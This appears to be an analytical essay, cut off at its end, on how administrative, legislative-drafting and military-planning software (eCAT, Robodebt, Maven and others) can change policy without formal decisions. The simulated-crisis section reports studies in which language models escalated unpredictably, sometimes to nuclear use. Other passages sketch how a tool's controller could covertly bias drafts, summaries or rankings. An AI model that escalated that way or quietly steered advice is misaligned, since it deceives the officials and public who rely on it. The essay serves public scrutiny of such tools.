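An agency can change what a legal rule does in practice by changing the software its staff must use to apply it. Talbert (2026), a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that such changes can escape both public debate and the courts. Talbert's main example comes from the Social Security Administration, which decides whether Americans are too disabled to work. Outsiders can check the example because the agency publishes the manual its staff follow. The agency completed about 2.36 million initial disability claims in the 2025 financial year, according to the *Limitation on Administrative Expenses* section of its 2027 budget request.

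### Five questions on a screen

State offices make the first decision on most claims, under federal rules. Examiners there have used a web program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which takes them through five questions that federal regulations prescribe.

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? | Refuse | Go to step 2 |
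| 2 | Does the claimant have a severe medical impairment? | Go to step 3 | Refuse |
| 3 | Does it match, or equal in severity, a condition on the official list? | Approve | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Can the claimant still do a previous job? | Refuse | Go to step 5 |
| 5 | Can the claimant do any other work that exists in the national economy? | Refuse | Approve |

eCAT chooses each screen based on the previous answers. In an example from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), an examiner who enters that a claimant is working gets a series of questions about the work, while an examiner who enters that the claimant is not working gets a different set. At the end, eCAT produces a Disability Determination Explanation, which sets out the reasons for the decision. Spencer (2013) told Congress in *Statement of Arthur R.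 Spencer, Associate Commissioner for Disability Programs* that the agency required its state decision makers to use eCAT.

Many examiners liked eCAT and told the inspectors that it helped new colleagues learn the job and made it hard to skip a step. But in some offices without proper training, most examiners decided the claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards, so the explanation sometimes left out part of their reasoning. The software had little influence on how those examiners thought, but it still determined what later readers would learn about their decisions.

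### The rule that never decides a case

Talbert's example concerns step 5. The regulations contain a grid of rules that combine a person's physical capacity with age, education and work experience. If a claimant fits a rule exactly, the rule "directs" the decision, and the examiner does not have to ask whether suitable jobs exist. For example, a 55-year-old with a high school education and unskilled experience who can do only light work counts as disabled. If the fit is not exact, the rule is only a "framework", and the examiner has to support the decision in another way, such as by naming up to three occupations that the claimant could still do.

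According to Talbert, the agency configured version 9.0 of eCAT so that examiners could not inadvertently use one of these rules, number 204.00, to direct a decision. In Talbert's view, this software change altered how the regulation worked without amending it.

Judging by the agency's manual, the software seems to have blocked a mistake that agency policy already prohibited, not a lawful line of reasoning. The Social Security Administration's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) says that rule 204.00 "never directs a determination" because it involves limitations other than physical strength, such as trouble following instructions. The software still allowed either outcome. The agency's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024) gives an example of each. A 35-year-old former dishwasher who cannot follow simple instructions gets benefits, while a 30-year-old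 former shop clerk whose medication controls her anxiety fairly well does not. If anything, the block protected claimants like the clerk from being refused without anyone considering which jobs they could do.

The eCAT change apparently dates from 2014, and these manual sections are dated later. But the sections cite rulings from the 1980s, so the policy behind them is probably older than the software.

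Talbert's point still holds in a narrower form. The ban on using rule 204.00 this way appears in a manual, which the agency can revise without asking the public. In March 2026 it rewrote its instructions on how examiners should explain their decisions, and the Social Security Administration's *Rationale Preparation (Initial Claims)* (2026) gives the effective date as "Upon Receipt". If the agency misread a regulation in its manual, an examiner working on paper might notice and object, but software that enforced the misreading would apply it to every claim, much as the Dutch student-grant computers applied a wrong reading of the law on travel costs.

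Talbert also describes eCAT as mandatory today, but the Social Security Administration appears to have largely replaced it. The agency's 2019 staff message, *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, announced a single program to replace 52 separate state systems. Its *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026), revised in October, mentions eCAT only for claims that offices processed in the past.

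The newer program has fixed choices too. Under the Social Security Administration's *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026), examiners select the result from a list of four and must tick a box before taking a shortcut through the questions about work. They must also explain their judgement in their own words, which leaves room for reasoning that no designer anticipated, and the agency forbids stock phrases in some of these explanations. But examiners put a note in the official explanation only if its subject is "material" to the decision. Other notes go on a separate worksheet. Changing what counts as material would therefore change what a later reader sees first.

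### What a court can see

If software left out a lawful option, a judge reading the file would see that the examiner considered some options and chose one, but not that another had been unavailable. The claimant could not complain that the examiner had refused the missing option, because nobody had asked the examiner to consider it.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) provides a clearer example than eCAT. Its risk-assessment software recommended whether to detain or release people while their immigration cases continued, until ICE removed "release" as a possible recommendation. Talbert cites a study which estimated that this halved the number of releases. Officers could still overrule the software, but they had to do so every time they wanted to release someone.

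Lawyers eventually found statistical evidence of a similar practice in New York. ICE data that civil liberties groups obtained under freedom-of-information law showed that the local office released about 47% of the people it rated as low risk before mid-2017, and about 3% over the next two years. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to consider each person individually again. A missing option can therefore leave evidence in the totals even when no single file contains any, provided that someone obtains those totals and the effect is large.

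Disability claimants who appeal far enough also have the protection of a new hearing before an administrative law judge, who does not have to follow the examiner's reasoning. If the case goes to federal court, the court mainly reviews the judge's decision. The agency completed about one hearing for every six initial claims in 2025. A hidden constraint on examiners would therefore do the most harm to people who accepted a refusal.

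Shared software could weaken this protection. According to the Social Security Administration's *National Organization of Social Security Claimants Representative Conference* (2025), a set of slides for claimants' lawyers, hearing offices began in March 2025 to receive IMAGEN, a medical-file review program that state examiners already had. If IMAGEN overlooked the same document at both levels, the new hearing might repeat the original mistake.

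The agency's internal checks also depend on how it selects cases. By law, its reviewers check at least half of certain approvals before they take effect. For refusals, a predictive model selects those most likely to be wrong. The slides present the review of refusals as a response to the concern that the agency cared only about mistaken approvals. Whoever adjusted the model could decide which kinds of wrongly refused claimants got a second review, without changing the eligibility rules.

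### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a much more serious case, because the government used an automated system to carry out a policy that required legislation it never obtained.

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on how much a person earned each fortnight. The tax office mostly holds totals for the year, or for the period a person spent in a job. The scheme divided each total evenly across the fortnights it covered. Unless the person supplied payslips or other proof, the system treated the average as real income and calculated a debt from it.

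A woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that it overpaid her by A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights and demands A$2,600, though she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose earnings hardly vary, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

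Officials had used averages before, but usually after a staff member had looked into the discrepancy. The new system removed most of that work. By late 2016 the government was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, as many as it used to conduct in a year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014, before the scheme started, that calculating debts from averages might not be consistent with the legislation. Early in 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no change was needed. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking what had happened to the earlier advice. Morrison rejected that finding.

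In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Carney's decisions were unpublished and settled only the individual cases, so the scheme continued for everyone else. A law firm reached a similar view in 2018, in draft advice that officials left as a draft. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient.

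By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the recipients' lawyers used evidence from the commission to reopen the case.

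Robodebt shows that a government can change policy through an automated system without legislation. No outside supplier, intruder or private interest took control of the system, and the ministers and officials who ran it held their posts lawfully. They wanted to save public money, an ordinary aim of government. Continuing the scheme after so many warnings is harder to excuse as honest error, but the main beneficiary was the government's own budget.

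The scheme also let the government avoid a vote it might have lost. The government did not control the Senate, so a bill to make averages count as proof of income would have needed support from other parties. Senators would have had to discuss cases like the woman who lost her job halfway through the year. Robodebt did not require sophisticated software, since its central calculation was simple division.

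### Choosing which regulations to repeal

Robodebt bypassed the process for making law, but AI can also be part of that process. American agencies write many of the country's binding rules under powers Congress has given them. Normally an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from the public, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule with its reasons. It has to do the same to repeal a rule.

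In July 2025, *The Washington Post* described a plan by DOGE to run about 200,000 federal rules through an AI tool. DOGE expected that around half of them were no longer required by law and could be eliminated. The housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had sometimes marked correctly worded regulations as inconsistent with the law. A White House spokesman said that the administration had not approved any single plan.

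The result of such a search depends a lot on the question. Congress often permits an agency to regulate something without requiring it to. An agency might have 1,000 safety rules, of which a statute requires 200 and permits another 780, while the remaining 20 exceed the agency's authority. A tool that looks for rules "not required by law" will list 800 of them, while one that looks for unlawful rules should list 20. Both lists could be accurate, but an official who received the first might believe that four-fifths of the rules had no legal basis. Someone who controlled the tool could also keep the rules that a favoured industry most dislikes on the list and remove the ones that protect it from competitors.

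The usual procedure for repealing a rule limits the software's influence. An agency head still has to sign the repeal, or, at agencies run by a commission, the members have to vote on it. Companies and campaigners can defend the rule during the comment period and sue afterwards. A court will then ask for the agency's reasons, and a model having listed the rule for repeal is not an adequate reason.

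An April 2025 order could remove part of that protection. In it, President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations that conflict with certain Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without inviting public comment where an exception in the law allows it. If an agency used AI to decide which rules conflict with those decisions, the AI's classifications would also determine which repeals the public could comment on beforehand. People could still sue, but only after the rule had been repealed.

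### Drafting rules and reading the comments

Agencies are also starting to write new rules with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini for first drafts, and had already tried it on an aviation rule that was not yet public. The department hoped to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues they wanted rules that were "good enough". *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern by July that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

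A draft rule contains hundreds of small choices, such as the definition of a "small operator" or the date by which airlines must replace a part. Whoever controls the drafting tool could influence these choices in many rules at once. Signing a draft takes less work than redoing it, and Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that control therefore moves to those who prepare the draft. But Niu's statistics concern how visible AI failures are in different countries, so they do not test whether drafters gain power.

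Competition between drafters limits bias best where each side can afford a drafter, as regulated industries can. If a biased drafter gave airlines an unusually short deadline, their lawyers would notice and propose a longer one. A clause that slightly favoured all airlines over their passengers would attract less scrutiny, because passengers seldom employ anyone to read draft rules.

Software could also influence rules through the way it summarises public comments. Popular proposals attract hundreds of thousands of comments, and software has long helped agencies to group identical letters. A language model can also summarise the arguments. Suppose 40,000 people comment on a rule about train brakes. Nearly all send one of three form letters, but one engineer points out that the proposed test does not work in freezing weather. A summary organised by the number of people making each point could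 omit the engineer's objection. Yet that objection is the most likely to matter in court, because agencies have to answer significant objections however few people raise them.

For the same reason, suppressing a comment is risky. The original normally stays on a public website, and the engineer knows that she sent it. If the final rule ignores her point, she can show a judge her comment and that the agency didn't answer it. Others can also download the comments and run their own analysis. An option that an examiner's software never offered leaves no comparable evidence.

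Outsiders can also try to influence the summary. After the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A broadband industry campaign had generated about 8.5 million of them supporting repeal, and one college student had submitted more than 7 million opposing it. Language models make it easy to word each fake comment differently, which would defeat software that looks for identical ones.

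### Bills and amendments

Unlike a regulation, a bill has to pass a legislative vote, but the legislators rarely write it themselves. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, date the first law written entirely by AI to 2023, in Brazil. The local law, in Porto Alegre, stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. A councillor had ChatGPT draft it and told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously. The secrecy about its author probably made little difference, because they had voted freely on a public text that took only a few minutes to read, but such secrecy could matter more with a 900-page tax bill.

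By the end of 2024, 20% of US state legislative staff said they used AI, and another 40% were considering it. Schneier and Sanders think the effect on power will depend on whose instructions the tools follow. If legislators' offices mainly use AI to turn the wishes of party leaders or interest groups into bills, legislators give up their own influence. But a legislator who alone controls a trustworthy tool may no longer need a lobbyist's help with drafting.

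Lobbyists and other outsiders already write a good deal of legislation. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today* and its partners found more than 10,000 state bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from texts supplied by industries and campaign groups. More than 2,100 became law. A biased drafting model would be one of many outside influences, but it would have an advantage over a lobbyist because legislators know a lobbyist has a client and may take the model for a neutral assistant.

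Someone controlling the model would have the best chance of making unnoticed changes in provisions that few people read closely, such as definitions, exemptions, start dates and references to other laws. Professional drafting offices, committee staff, opposition parties and the second chamber all have a chance to catch these changes, but if they all check the bill with the same model, their reviews are less independent than they look. A model with a hidden bias toward one company could insert a helpful exemption for one office and leave it out when another office asked for a list of problems.

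French deputies propose thousands of amendments to the annual budget bill, and ministers need a position on each. The tax administration built a language model, LLaMandement, which it first used on the 2024 budget. The model sends each amendment to the right team, summarises it and helps officials prepare the minister's notes for the debate. Whoever controlled the model could make it describe amendments as more technical or more expensive than they were, or send them to teams likely to oppose them.

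Normally this would affect only the government's advice, because an amendment's author can correct a bad summary during the debate before deputies vote. But the French constitution lets a government pass a budget without a vote on the text, unless deputies bring the government down, and the government then chooses which amendments to keep. It used this power for the 2024 budget, so for many amendments the administration that had the software made the decision that counted. Nothing suggests that the model's summaries were biased, but the case shows that such a tool matters more when the constitution lets a government avoid a vote.

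### What a bill will cost

An estimate of a bill's cost can determine whether the bill reaches a vote. Suppose a legislature has set aside $1.4 billion for a new benefit of $2,000 a year, for which a million people would qualify. If the estimator expects 60% of them to claim it, the estimated cost is $1.2 billion and the bill can proceed. If the estimator expects 75%, the cost is $1.5 billion, which exceeds the limit. Both estimates may be defensible. An AI system that produced such estimates, or only selected the earlier programmes on which they were based, could block a bill by favouring the higher figure, without changing the bill's text.

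Even without AI, a single assumption can greatly change a bill's estimated effect on deficits, as it did in the US Senate in 2025. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's version of President Trump's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republican leaders chose a different baseline, which treated expiring tax cuts as permanent. Against that baseline, the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion.

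The change was public, because the budget office published both figures and independent economists criticised the second. The Senate still passed the bill, by 51 votes to 50. Rival estimators had alerted senators and voters to the assumption, but they could not stop a majority that preferred it. They would be more useful against a hidden change, which works only if nobody notices that the figure depends on a choice of assumption.

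Legislatures can also make it easier to produce a rival estimate. The French National Assembly has built LexImpact, a simulator that lets deputies test how a tax change would affect households and government revenue. Its formulas and code are public, so an opposition party that distrusts a ministry's figure can run the calculation itself and identify which assumption differs. However, LexImpact covers only some taxes and benefits, and it still needs official data, so a ministry that controlled the data could influence both its own estimate and its critics'.

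### One system for the whole process in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates plans to combine several of these tasks. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, public services and data on the laws' effects. AI will then suggest new laws and amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. These are announced aims and do not show how much of any law the software has written since.

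Under this plan, the same system could identify a problem, draft the solution and measure whether it worked. Someone who controlled it could make a favoured policy look successful by choosing how to measure success, then use the apparent success to justify the next amendment. In the American process, by contrast, the budget office, opposing parties and companies affected by the law would each have their own figures.

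In the Emirates, fewer independent votes could block a change to the law. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the Federal National Council's 40 members, and voters whom the rulers have selected elect the rest. The council can debate a bill and propose changes, but it cannot stop the rulers from enacting it. The rulers already make the country's laws, so they would not need to take control of a drafting system to change them. The people who run the system for them might gain more from controlling it, especially if the rulers came to approve most of its suggestions without a second draft for comparison.

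## How planning software could shape military strategy

Generals, like legislators, mostly choose between drafts that other people have written. Suppose a government orders a regional military command to keep a strait open to merchant ships. The command's staff first compiles intelligence on who is threatening the ships, from where and why. It turns the order into a list of aims, some of which may be targets to attack. It then drafts several courses of action, such as escorting convoys or striking missile sites on the coast, and compares them. After the commander picks one, the staff allocates ships, aircraft and supplies to it. Finally, the commander, the defence secretary or the president approves the plan.

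### What the software does now

In the US armed forces, software is used in every step before approval. The main program is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to find people and vehicles in drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes its current functions. The table combines these functions with other programs that the Pentagon has announced or researchers have proposed.

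| Step | What software does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence picture | Merges data sources, labels objects in images, summarises reports | In use |
| Targets or aims | Flags possible targets and helps to set priorities | In use |
| Courses of action | Drafts options, compares them and plays them out in simulations | Drafting in use, automated wargames announced |
| Allocation of forces | Ranks the forces available for a strike, plans air missions and resupply | Ranking in use, the rest proposed |
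| Approval | Shows options and passes on orders | People decide |

The third row matters most for strategy. Maven can draft possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The Pentagon wants another programme, Thunderforge, to go further by drafting operations plans, running automated wargames and comparing the risks of each option, first for the commands that cover the Indo-Pacific and Europe, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. A third programme, Agent Network, uses AI agents that continuously scan intelligence systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says commanders remain in charge of every decision.

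Allocation is less advanced. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how similar tools could help resupply ammunition and plan daily air missions, which now follow a 72-hour cycle. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

### Checking the figures from Iran

Maven's largest test so far was Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day over 38 days. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

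Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* attributes a much higher figure, more than 5,000 targets a day, to an official at the agency that analyses satellite images. At 5,000 a day, the campaign would have struck 190,000 targets, so the official may have been describing how many the system could process. The same article says that the military handled fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven. CSIS reports claims that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models then made it another five times faster. Multiplying 100 by ten and then by five gives 5,000, but the claim of a fivefold gain comes from one anonymous official.

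None of this shows how much of the pace was due to software. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the number of strikes "doesn't have to be because of AI". The United States had also sent bombers, aircraft carriers and several types of fighter. The Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that Maven had cut "targeting timelines from days into seconds" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*), but also said that coordinating targets in the region now took hours instead of weeks. A popular comparison, in which 20 people using Maven matched a team of 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, comes from exercises.

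The evidence that the military relies on Maven is stronger. A senior official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Control of Maven has also become more concentrated. Two Pentagon bodies shared responsibility for it until a March 2026 memo gave oversight to one of them, the AI office. All of Maven's language models came from Anthropic, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon led another official to promise that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one supplier.

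### Steering a choice that the commander still makes

Someone who controlled the assumptions in a planning system could influence a commander without giving any orders. In the example of the strait, suppose the software scores the drawbacks of each course of action and ranks the lowest score first. Escorting convoys scores 4. Striking the missile sites scores 1 if the other country backs down and 10 if it retaliates. If the chance that it backs down is 70%, the expected score for striking is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7, so striking ranks first. If the chance is 60%, the expected score is 4.6, so escorting ranks first.

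The ranking of the two options reverses when the estimated probability of a foreign government's reaction reaches two-thirds. Nobody can predict such a reaction precisely enough to know whether its probability is above or below that threshold. An analyst who wanted a war could therefore enter 70% and give the same reasons as an analyst who honestly believed that estimate.

Planning software can also leave out an option, as ICE's detention software left out "release." The software might generate 20 courses of action and discard 17 because they would take more than ten days to reopen the strait. If the ten-day limit was somebody's guess at what the government would tolerate, the software has ruled out slower options, perhaps including negotiation, because of that guess. The commander would see three sound plans and would not know that the software had discarded the others.

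As with the ministry's grants, the choice of measure matters. A system that scored plans by the number of targets destroyed, rather than the number of ships passing safely, would favour strikes and report progress for as long as they continued.

Stanley describes Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" shared by everyone from the front-line operator to the president. Sharing one picture prevents much confusion, but it also lets an error or a deliberate bias reach every level at once. Separate staffs with separate information used to have a chance of noticing such problems. No public evidence shows that anyone has deliberately biased Maven. The best evidence that planning methods can narrow a president's choices is more than sixty years old.

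### The first integrated nuclear war plan

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the American plan for nuclear war. Its first version, SIOP-62, took effect in 1961. Before then, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Navy and the regional commands each made their own plans, and several of these forces might have attacked the same target. The Navy was also about to deploy its Polaris missile submarines, which the Air Force wanted to put under SAC.

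In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent, then an Air Force officer, recalls advising a superior to drop the demand for command of the Navy's submarines. He says he proposed a joint planning group instead, located next to the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha and led by SAC's commander, with an admiral as deputy. The Air Force could then have a single plan without having to win command of the submarines. In August 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, set up a planning staff along these lines under SAC's General Thomas Power. The Navy kept its submarines, but a staff led by the Air Force now planned their missiles' targets.

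The staff received general goals from above and had to turn them into numbers, including the "assurance", or probability, that at least one weapon would reach a target. If each weapon has a chance *p* of getting through, *n* weapons give an assurance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 60%, raising the required assurance from 80% to 97% doubles the number of weapons needed from two (which give 84%) to four (about 97%). The historian David Rosenberg found evidence that the staff sought assurances as high as 97% for the first 200 aim points, according to Unredacted (2011).

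The staff's method of estimating damage also raised the number of weapons, because it counted mainly blast and left out fire and fallout, making each weapon seem less destructive than it would be. Lynn Eden's 2004 book *Whole World on Fire* traces how planners kept omitting fire damage for decades. Under SIOP-62, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons, though a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki (National Security Archive).

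The plan amounted to one enormous attack. According to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), US forces with enough warning would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Unredacted reports estimates of 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended a briefing in December 1960, recalled someone asking whether the planners could leave China out if it was not in the war. General Power said they could, but he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan".

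President Eisenhower approved the plan shortly before leaving office, though he reportedly said later that it frightened the devil out of him. President Kennedy received a briefing on it in September 1961. The briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), describes the plan as "designed for execution as a whole". Its options mostly reflected how much time the forces would have to prepare, so they gave Kennedy little choice about whom to attack or what to spare. The military's reason was that bombers and missiles had to arrive in a careful sequence, and sparing one country's air defences could endanger crews flying on to another.

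### How civilians tried to regain a choice

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, called the expected fallout "fantastic" and ordered alternatives. That same September, during a crisis over Berlin, Carl Kaysen, an economist working as a White House aide, argued that the plan might not suit the war Kennedy could face, and sketched a much smaller attack. A Joint Chiefs of Staff memo, *Memorandum for General Parker* (1961), describes his White House job as "presumably temporary" but credits him with considerable influence.

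The next version, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962, shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, and offered five main options (Burr, 2007, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*). Yet a 1964 review still included an option to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable" societies. In the Nixon years Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, complained that it was immoral for a president's only option to be killing 80 million people. The Pentagon set up a panel under John Foster, its research director, to look for smaller options (National Security Archive, 2005). In January 1974 Nixon ordered the planners to provide them, and the revised plan took effect two years later.

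Presidents always had the authority to change the plan, but they needed about fifteen years to get substantially smaller options into it. They had to find civilians who could understand the calculations, get them access, and then wait for the planning staff to rewrite thousands of connected assignments.

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the original plan. Rosenberg's 1983 article *The Origins of Overkill* emphasises the momentum of the Air Force's own planning, which Eisenhower never brought under control. Other documents spread the responsibility more widely. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, criticised the overkill, but his *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* reported that the staff was following Joint Chiefs of Staff directives, which rested on a policy that Eisenhower had approved. National Security Archive (2018) shows that later policymakers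 continued to accept massive attack options. There is a related dispute over whether a president could have used SIOP-63's five options in the confusion of a nuclear war.

SIOP-62 is a doubtful example of capture. The Air Force gained influence and had an interest in a plan that required more bombers, but its planners pursued goals that their superiors had at least loosely set. SIOP-62 is a much clearer example of technical choices limiting a leader whose legal authority never changed.

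### Language models in simulated crises

The planners in Omaha calculated damage, but a language model can also estimate how an enemy will react. In the example of the strait, that estimate determined the ranking. Several research groups have tested what models recommend in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models in three simulated scenarios, one of them peaceful at the start. In each run, eight copies of the same model each controlled an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some runs, often in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual safety training and would be a poor choice of adviser.

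For the 2024 paper *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked models to simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but could be more aggressive, and their behaviour depended on which model the researchers used. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious flaw if planners might use the model to predict how particular leaders will behave.

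A benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often suggested milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in the 2026 paper *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 tended to hold back in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

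Replacing one model with another, or adding a deadline to the scenario, could therefore change the advice that a planning staff receives. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether AI would push a real government towards war. The models mostly acted alone, without advisers or allies to answer to, and chose from actions listed by the games' designers. Their choices had no real consequences, and human players also take risks in games that they would avoid in life. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and none of the studies tested a classified planning system working alongside experienced staff.

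### The double black box

Kistiakowsky and two colleagues studied the planning staff's methods and explained to Eisenhower what was wrong with them. Someone sent to inspect a modern planning system might learn less. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the problem a "double black box". As Rozenshtein summarises it, the inner box is the AI model, whose conclusions even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps the public, most of Congress and usually the courts from seeing how the government uses the model.

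Military secrecy and the difficulty of understanding the software each make the other harder to overcome. If a congressional committee asked why the software had ranked a strike as the top option in the strait, the department could withhold the scenario as classified. Even with the scenario, the committee would need experts with security clearance to test the model, and it would depend on the department for access. Courts are even less likely to help, because they generally avoid second-guessing military decisions. Rozenshtein adds that some AI operations will finish before outsiders could intervene.

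But much of what could steer a plan lies only in the outer box. The assumed 70% chance that a country backs down and the ten-day limit on reopening the strait are ordinary numbers, which anyone with access could read and question if the system stores them with the plan. Strategy also usually takes weeks or months, which leaves more time for questions than a cyberattack does. The inner box matters most when a model produces the estimate itself and supports it with only a plausible paragraph.

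### The checks that remain

The armed services compete for money and missions, so each has a reason to attack a plan that sidelines it. Navy leaders criticised the overkill in SIOP-62, and the White House's science adviser shared their concern, but the plan went ahead. This rivalry is a better check when the services have their own analysts and data. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A Navy analyst may now see the data behind an Air Force proposal more easily but find it harder to produce an analysis that contradicts it.

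Allies can refuse to take part. In March 2003, Turkey's parliament voted down a plan for American troops to invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the Pentagon had to give up its northern ground attack. Allied staffs can also challenge American intelligence, but they are less independent when they use the same tools. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's own version of Maven became fully operational on 22 June 2026. Governments would still decide whether to send troops or lend bases.

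Commanders and their staffs can reject the software's advice. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Manson recounts that when Project Maven first sent its algorithms to Somalia, the labels flickered and the analysts soon stopped using them. The project then sent someone to work beside the analysts and persuade them to try again. Later an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes that the analysts had all missed, and some doubters changed their minds.

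There were reasons for that trust, but it can turn into automation bias. Checking also takes time, and more than 1,000 targets in a day averages about one every 86 seconds. However, many officers were working at once, and they had presumably studied some of the targets long before the war.

Mistakes missed in planning can become apparent once an attack is carried out. On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. According to Breaking Defense, the reported cause was outdated intelligence. The strike became widely known almost at once, but the public evidence does not establish whether Maven contributed to it.

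Results over several years can be just as hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that harm to civilians rose after Maven's early use in Somalia began, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This weighs against claims that AI made the strikes more precise, but it does not prove that AI caused the increase, because President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

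Feedback is weakest for the largest decisions. A crew can often see the same day whether it hit a building, but people may argue for decades about whether a campaign made their country safer. The United States never carried out the SIOP, its plan for nuclear war, so only people who saw the calculations could show that the planners had misjudged the damage.

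## A formal model of misuse that stays within the rules

A new government can misuse an agency by revising a plan until it passes the agency's checks, without tampering with the agency's software or switching the checks off. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers models this kind of misuse mathematically. The paper draws on research showing that leaders who dismantle democracy now often do so through formally lawful steps.

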